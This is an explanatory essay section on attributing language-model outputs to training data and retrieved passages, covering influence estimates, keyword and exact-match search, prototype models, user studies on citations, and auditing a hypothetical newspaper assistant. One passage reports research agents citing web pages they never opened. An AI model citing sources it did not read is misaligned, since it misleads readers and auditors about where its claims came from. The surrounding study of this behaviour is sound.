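The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text, written ∇L, is a list with one number per weight, which gives how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. For a training example z and an output q, the influence score is

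I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, a square table with an entry for every pair of weights, which describes how the average training loss curves. Its inverse converts the gradient of one example's loss into the distance the weights would move without that example. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on q after removing z. A high score means the output would become less likely without the example.

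The table H makes the formula impractical. According to *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a plain calculation takes time on the order of np² + p³ for n training examples and p weights. With eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries.

Researchers therefore approximate H or drop it. TracIn drops it, multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds the products, at several points during training. For example, if a model has only two weights and an output's gradient is (2, 1), a training example with gradient (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so a training step on it makes the output more likely. An example with gradient (1, −2) scores 0 and has no effect. A long document with gradient (30, −50) scores 10, the highest of the three, although it pushes the second weight in the wrong direction. Dividing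 each gradient by its length corrects this by lowering the long document's score to 0.08, while the first example scores 0.99.

Even the exact formula rests on doubtful assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that it assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of neural networks seldom train that long. Training twice on the same data also gives different models, and this variation can hide the effect of one example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

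### Keyword search does better on facts

Akyürek and colleagues built a benchmark, FTRACE, to test whether influence methods can find where a model learned a fact. They used about 552,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts that other researchers had labelled with the facts they state. They blanked out names in the sentences and trained mT5, a Google language model, to fill them in. The test questions asked for the same facts, such as a person's place of birth, in fixed wording. The labels showed which training sentences stated each answer.

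Each method ranked a shortlist for every question, because scoring the whole collection would have taken too much computation. The shortlist held all the supporting sentences, the 100 that BM25 ranked highest, 100 with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. This favoured the influence methods, which did not have to find the supporting sentences among half a million.

The score was the average of 1/rank for the first supporting sentence, so always ranking one first would score 1 and always ranking one second would score 0.5. BM25 scored highest, at 0.78, even though it only counts shared words and doesn't use the model. TracIn scored 0.62 at best, comparing the model's internal vectors scored 0.64, and combining these two methods scored 0.68. The combination roughly matched BM25 on the share of supporting sentences in the top ten.

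The revised version of the paper adds a test more favorable to influence methods. mT5's original training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have partly learned many of the facts from other pages. Once a model predicts something well, its gradients shrink towards zero, and later examples appear to have no influence. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained mT5 on invented facts and reduced the word overlap between questions and sentences. TracIn scored a perfect 1.00, against 0.88 for BM25. Influence methods can evidently find a source when the fact is new to the model, but most facts people ask about appear in many documents.

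BM25 still outperforms gradient methods at tracing real facts in newer models. *DATE-LM* (2025) reran FTRACE on a Pythia model and a Llama model, each with about one billion weights. BM25 scored 0.68 on the Pythia model and 0.80 on the Llama model, while the best gradient method scored 0.35 and 0.32. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) attributes part of the gradient methods' weakness to redundant documents and distractors, and improves the rankings by scoring single tokens before whole documents.

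### The sentences that teach a fact

FTRACE assumes that a model learned each fact from the sentences that state it. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces another gradient method, tested this assumption. TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding the supporting sentences, scoring 0.42 against 0.77. But retraining the model without TRAK's top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy on the affected questions by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's. Removing the sentences that actually stated the facts lowered it by only 12%.

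A model can get a fact right even if no single training sentence states it. Someone who knows that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt can name the country. A model may also learn from the form of a sentence, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it produce "Korean". The original training on Wikipedia may also explain some of the resilience, since removing sentences from the later training doesn't undo it. But the same limitation applied to the sentences TRAK selected, and removing those still had about three times the effect.

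Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found the same split at a much larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with eight billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text and searched all 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, and the index takes up 87 terabytes. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a text embedding model.

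| Method | Score for finding supporting passages | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.64 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | +2.11% |

The last column is somewhat biased towards TrackStar, because a gradient method predicts almost exactly what one extra training step will do. It also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start. TRAK's retraining experiment avoids both problems but used a small model and 50 questions. Together, the two results are strong evidence that supporting and influential examples are often different.

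Many of TrackStar's top passages gave the model a basis for guessing the answer. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a Californian professor called Alemayehu Mariam, whose first name suggests Ethiopia. For the native language of a Dutch poet, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other top passages were irrelevant, such as a page about a comics podcast for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. An auditor who read the passage about the professor might reasonably suspect that the model had guessed. A supporting passage from BM25 would have concealed that possibility.

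Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's top passages supported the answers more often as models got larger and were trained for longer. The gap may therefore be smaller in today's largest models, but the study tested no model with more than eight billion parameters.

Sindlinger and colleagues investigated what a model needs in order to learn a fact. They trained one small model on all of English Wikipedia and another without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one part, unless that name was very common. The full model learned about 660 of 3,221 facts, and the filtered model still got roughly 400 of those right, choosing each answer from an average of about 32 options. The filter may have missed some mentions, but many of the correct answers evidently did not depend on the sentences that stated the facts.

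For the 261 facts that the filtered model did lose, only 19% of the top ten training sentences by influence score named both parts of the fact, and 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because dividing by the gradient's length exaggerates the importance of very short texts. The methods did better on grammar. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the construction.

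### Searching for the exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches training data for wording identical to a model's output, rather than estimating which examples influenced it. The tool works on the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. For the largest model, with 32 billion weights, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

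The search uses a suffix array, a list with one entry for each position in the training data. Each entry represents the text from that position onwards. The entries are in dictionary order, so those that start with the same phrase are next to each other. To find a phrase, a program looks at the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching trillions of entries this way takes only about 42 steps.

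For each position in a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the training data. It does this with a single lookup in a sorted index of the training data, searching for all the text from that position to the end of the answer. The full text is almost never there, but the entries on either side of where it would belong share the longest opening with it. OLMoTrace keeps the matches that are longest and have the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance with BM25. On 98 real conversations, the search took 4.5 seconds on average without GPUs.

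In one example, OLMo's output includes the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The user can open a training document with the same words and follow the link to its source. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

A match doesn't show that a document influenced the output. The same phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the tool displays only ten. The model may have learned the phrase from one of the others, or from paraphrases that an exact search can't find. In another example, OLMo solves a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation appears in the training data. The match can't show whether the model recalled that line or worked it out.

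A match also doesn't show that the matching document supports the model's output, since the words could come from a novel, a joke or a page that quotes a claim to refute it. A long match of unusual words is good evidence that the model memorised the text, just as the length of RETRO's *Hamlet* passage ruled out coincidence, but it doesn't identify which copy the model learned from.

Small changes in wording can make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another tracing method, because each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

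### Recognising a reworded source

A trained program can do better than exact search when an answer is worded differently from its source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), all at Microsoft, tried to find the document that supports an answer even if the two share few words. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then further trained nine open models on these articles and rewritten versions of them. A model that knows an invented fact must have learned it from this collection, so the correct source is known, unlike in tests on real facts.

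Li and colleagues asked the models five short questions about each article, directly and in disguised forms. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts that answered the questions. They then trained a program to rank real sources above decoys, using text embeddings and the models' internal vectors.

On articles held back from its training, the program placed a correct source in the top ten for 52% of answers, compared with 37% for the best of eleven text-matching methods, which did not include BM25. The figures were 77% and 56% for direct questions, but 18% and 12% for questions that asked about the fact indirectly. An auditor who read the top ten documents for each of those indirect answers would usually miss the source.

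Li and colleagues say that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation", even though the facts could have come only from this collection. The models trained on several versions of each article, and the test counts any version that contains the facts as correct, so deleting the top-ranked version before training might not have changed the answer.

### Making the model traceable by design

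Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, change the model itself instead of analysing it afterwards. In an ordinary network, the last layer produces a vector z, and a matrix W turns it into a score for every possible next token. Their design, PRISM, first splits z into a small number of "prototypes" and a remainder:

scores = W r + Σᵢ aᵢ W pᵢ

Each prototype pᵢ is a vector learned in training. The number aᵢ is its similarity to z, and the model uses only the most similar prototypes, 32 out of 16,384 in the largest model. The remainder r is what the prototypes don't capture. During training, an extra loss term pulls each prototype towards the vectors of real text, so it ends up near a group of similar training contexts.

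One PRISM model trained on children's stories had to continue the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". One prototype, near training texts containing set phrases, favoured "bit". Another, near texts about practical help, favoured "help" and "work". A third favoured "love" and "care".

Since the scores are sums, anyone can calculate how much each prototype added. Suppose the remainder gives "bit" 1.0 and "help" 1.5, the set-phrase prototype adds 3.0 to "bit" and 0.5 to "help", and the practical-help prototype adds 0.5 to "bit" and 2.0 to "help". "Bit" wins by 4.5 to 4.0. Without the set-phrase prototype, "help" would win by 3.5 to 1.5.

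This resembles the arithmetic of kNN-LM, except that kNN-LM adds up tokens from actual training examples. PRISM doesn't read training text while it predicts. Afterwards, a program looks up the contexts near each active prototype so that people can inspect them.

The design slows training only slightly, since the largest model trained at 97% of the rate of an ordinary one. The loss in prediction quality is larger. The table shows average accuracy on seven standard tests, with perplexity in brackets (lower is better), after training on 10 billion tokens.

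| Weights and training text | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.2% (21.5) | 42.9% (23.6) |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.4% (16.2) | 45.2% (18.4) |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.9% (15.2) | 49.0% (16.0) |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.7% (15.5) | 47.3% (17.9) |

PRISM had worse perplexity than the ordinary model in every comparison. On Nemotron-CC, a collection that included code and scientific data, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the accuracy that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion.

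To test the prototypes, Ley and colleagues picked out 86 associated with sexual vocabulary and subtracted their contributions during generation. A language model graded 50,000 pairs of outputs on a scale from 0 to 2. The subtraction lowered the average score for sexual content from 0.67 to 0.15 and hardly changed the score for quality. In another experiment, they learned small adjustments to the active prototypes for four multiple-choice tests, which raised average accuracy by 2.7 points. The same procedure gained only 0.3 points with features extracted from the finished model by a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for interpreting networks.

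In one correction, the question was what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, and the model first chose "white light". The adjustment weakened a prototype for colour and brightness, strengthened others for electricity and heat, and changed the answer to "heat". The training texts near the strengthened prototypes explain that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat.

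These experiments show that the prototypes affect the output, but not that the texts near a prototype caused the prediction. Ley and colleagues did not retrain the model without the texts about light bulbs, and they leave retraining to future work. Their claim that suppression is "effectively removing the impact of given data subsets" is too strong, because those texts also shaped the rest of the network, which suppression does not change. That part of the network is as opaque as any other network, and it determines which prototypes become active.

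PRISM also speeds up influence estimates. Each training token activates only a few prototypes, so a program can store a short record for each token instead of recomputing gradients. On the 124-million-weight model, this method was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the Hessian formula, and the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially. But EK-FAC also only estimates influence, so the overlap doesn't show that either ranking is right.

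### Compared with retrieval during prediction

An auditor can find a text that supports a model's answer even if the model didn't use retrieval. BM25, a keyword search method, can search the training collection after any model has answered, without access to the weights. OLMoTrace can also show that a model's wording already existed in its training data. An outsider can run such searches months later with only the answer and the collection, without a log. But outsiders often can't get the collection, because most developers don't publish their training data.

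Retrieval is still better for testing influence, because every practical substitute for retraining relies on an estimate that researchers have seldom been able to check at full scale. PRISM comes closest to offering a quick test, but an auditor can switch off only a prototype, which reflects many documents.

Retrieval also makes errors easier to fix. Correcting a retrieved page usually corrects the next answer, but if an influence method traces a wrong date in a model's output to a training document, correcting that document does not change the already trained model.

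However, tests on retrieved passages can't identify which training data influenced an answer through the model's weights. Only the tracing methods try to do this, and for facts, their top candidates often include a passage about someone with a similar name. An auditor of a system like RETRO would need to rerun it without the retrieved passages to measure their effect, and also estimate the influence of training data through the weights.

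## What readers and auditors can do with retrieved sources

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer is likely to read the retrieved passages to decide whether to believe it, and will seldom rerun the model to measure each passage's influence. Several experiments have measured how well people judge answers by reading the passages.

### Catching wrong answers

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to accept or reject answers that a system had found in Wikipedia. Each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned a 15-cent bonus for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. Each group had 75 workers.

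Workers who only heard the answer judged 57.2% of cases correctly. This rose to 68.1% when they also heard how confident the system was, and to 75.6% when they heard the Wikipedia sentence containing the answer as well. The best group read a whole passage on screen and scored 77.6%. No group saw the answer on screen without a passage, so the spoken results are the fairer comparison.

Even the workers with a passage on screen accepted 30% of the wrong answers. Most mistakes involved a plausible passage that didn't answer the question. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and showed a passage describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, and many workers accepted this although the passage gave 30 as the total for two leagues of 15 teams each.

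Passages may help readers less when a fluent explanation comes with them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked true and false claims that other people had written to be hard to judge. Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and to 74% with a ChatGPT verdict and explanation based on the same passages. Workers took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages.

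When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, however, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people with no help. People who saw both the passages and the explanation were right 43% of the time. Their display was the most like that of a real assistant, which gives an answer along with its sources. These figures are rough, because each group had 16 people who saw only four or five such claims each.

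*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied explanations and sources separately. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with help from an invented assistant that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were correct.

| Shown with the assistant's answer | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
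|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people resist wrong answers, though most still followed them. (The scores are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.)

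The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, and people behave as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

links only: 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a)

explanation and links: 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a)

The second figure is higher once the assistant's accuracy, *a*, exceeds about 0.57. Most assistants are probably more accurate than that on everyday questions, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy will choose the display that makes errors harder to notice.

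Specialists can be misled too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw an assistant's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

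The assistant was right more often on questions where most raters found a supporting passage (92.9%) than on the others (65.8%). In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage supported it.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations can make wrong answers more persuasive. That is plausible, but every physician in the study saw citations, so the results can't show how physicians would have reacted without them. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may also have been more likely to think the passage supported it.

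### Showing people training examples

The passages in these experiments came from reference works and web pages, not from a list of the model's training examples. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested training images by asking 320 people to decide whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and one group also saw the three nearest training images with the same label.

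The neighbours raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% on ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, but lowered it from 61.7% to 57.2% on dog breeds. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. Few people can tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter this way, so similar-looking neighbours made some wrong labels seem right.

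The researchers had altered a third of the pictures to fool the classifier. On ordinary dog photographs, in the proportions that occur in practice, the group with neighbours did best. The loss on dogs therefore came largely from the altered pictures.

A program looked up the neighbours after this classifier had chosen its label, so they didn't affect the choice, but they could still help people check it. In all of these experiments, people judged whether a prediction was right. None used the test Jacovi and Goldberg suggest, in which people predict the model's output from the passages or examples, so the results don't show that anyone understood why the model made its prediction.

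### Trusting sources without opening them

Citations increase trust even when they had no part in producing the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each reply. The program wrote the reply first and then searched the web for pages to cite. Participants trusted replies with citations more than replies without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Some participants received replies with random citations taken from other people's questions, and they trusted these less than replies with relevant citations.

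*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 4,927 participants, in which links raised trust equally whether or not they were valid. The two results differ possibly because a random link often leads to an obviously unrelated subject, while an invented one can look right until someone opens it.

Citations may stop affecting trust once an error is obvious. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's reply with source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. These indicators changed people's ratings slightly, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the reply was correct, which users outside an experiment often never find out.

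Readers could check more answers by opening the cited sources, but they rarely do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center. Only about 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries led to a click on a source cited in the summary. The data are from March 2025, and the count covers only the first three sources in each summary.

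People check sources more often in studies that ask them to judge answers, but still rarely. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania had 12 students use nine assistants. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked citations in fewer than 10% of the replies that had them, even though moving the mouse over a citation counted as checking. Changing the layout may not help much, since *Seeing to Think?* (2026) reports less than one click per round on the full text of a source in every design it tested.

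In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they had not. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, but the sources were mostly accurate, so reading them probably helped.

These low rates seem inconsistent with what people say about themselves. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 39 said they never verify answers. People checking elsewhere may explain some of the gap, since the most common method respondents reported was looking up further information online.

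Some readers also assume that a cited source influenced the answer, but opening the page can't confirm this. In an earlier part of their study, Kim and colleagues interviewed a participant who took a citation to mean that the assistant gave the information "because it came from this source".

### What an auditor needs

To test how retrieved passages influence a prediction, an auditor needs a log, fixed versions of the model and memory, and permission to search the memory and rerun the prediction with chosen passages removed.

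The citations on screen are a poor substitute for the log. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a review of audits of AI search, warns against treating them as a complete record of what a system retrieved. They may omit pages the system read and include pages it hardly read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examined five agents that search the web and write reports. Two that used OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30% of the pages they cited, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Two Claude models fetched at most 3.5% of the pages they cited.

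The agents relied mostly on the contents of the search results. In some cases the results were encrypted, so the researchers couldn't see how much of each page had reached the model. An outside auditor who can't see the input can't repeat the prediction, or remove a passage to test whether the prediction changes.

Keeping the model fixed can be just as difficult. Chanda and colleagues chose a model with downloadable weights for their physicians because, they write, a clinic can't keep one version of a model that is available only through an API. Si and colleagues could name the dated version of ChatGPT they used, but that helps an auditor only while the provider still offers that version.

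### A complaint about a false statement

Suppose a newspaper has an assistant that searches its archive. The assistant tells a reader, citing an article, that a court convicted a local dentist of insurance fraud. The court actually acquitted her, and she complains.

The log lists five articles that the model received. The cited one says only that prosecutors had charged the dentist, so it doesn't support the statement. Another reports the conviction of a different dentist with the same surname. The other three are about her practice. The auditor also searches the archive and finds a report of her acquittal. The model didn't receive this report because the retrieval system had ranked it ninth.

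The auditor then runs the question 20 times with each of several sets of articles. Repeated runs are necessary because, as Ning and Li found, the same question and passages can produce different answers. The results might look like this:

| Articles supplied | Answers that say "convicted" |
|---|---|
| The original five | 17 of 20 |
| Without the cited article | 16 of 20 |
| Without the article on the other dentist | 3 of 20 |
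| None | 1 of 20 |
| The original five and the acquittal report | 6 of 20 |

The cited article made almost no difference to the error, which depended mainly on an article that the assistant didn't cite. The uncited article is true, so deleting it would be a bad remedy. Adding the acquittal report helps but leaves 6 false answers in 20. The newspaper could also add the other dentist's full name and town to the article about him, and the auditor could test this correction in the same way, with several wordings of the question.

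With only the answer and its citation, the auditor could have shown that the cited article didn't support the statement, but not where the error came from.

Even complete records would leave some questions open. The reruns show that the model confused two people, but not what in the network caused this. The one false answer given without any articles could be a guess or come from something in the training data. If 15 of the 20 answers without articles had been false, the weights alone would have been enough to produce the error. Correcting the archive might then not fix it, and finding the training text responsible would require the much less certain tracing methods. The log of one conversation also doesn't show how many other readers received the same false statement.

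### When the memory is confidential

A memory built from a published newspaper archive is easy to open to an auditor. The assistant for physicians, however, searched a collection that included clinical guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook and thousands of case reports. Anyone allowed to read that whole collection could read the textbook without buying it. If a clinic added its own patient records, it could not let outsiders read them freely. Chanda and colleagues think such a system must run on the clinic's own computers.

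The model can also copy private text, such as a letter, from the memory into its answers, just as RETRO copied *Hamlet*. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting each search to documents the user has permission to read. But two people who ask the same question may then get different answers, and an auditor will need a record of each user's permissions to find out why.

An operator could let an auditor read everything under a duty of confidentiality while showing users only short excerpts or nothing. The system would then be auditable but not transparent, and the dentist would have to take the auditor's word for what the passages said.

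Keeping logs for audits can also conflict with privacy, because logs hold users' questions and copies of the retrieved text. If someone has a private document removed from the memory, the log may still contain it. Deleting that copy too would destroy the evidence of how the document affected earlier answers. The operator could instead keep only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. An auditor would then need another copy of the document to rerun the prediction, and could use the fingerprint to confirm that this copy matches what the model received.
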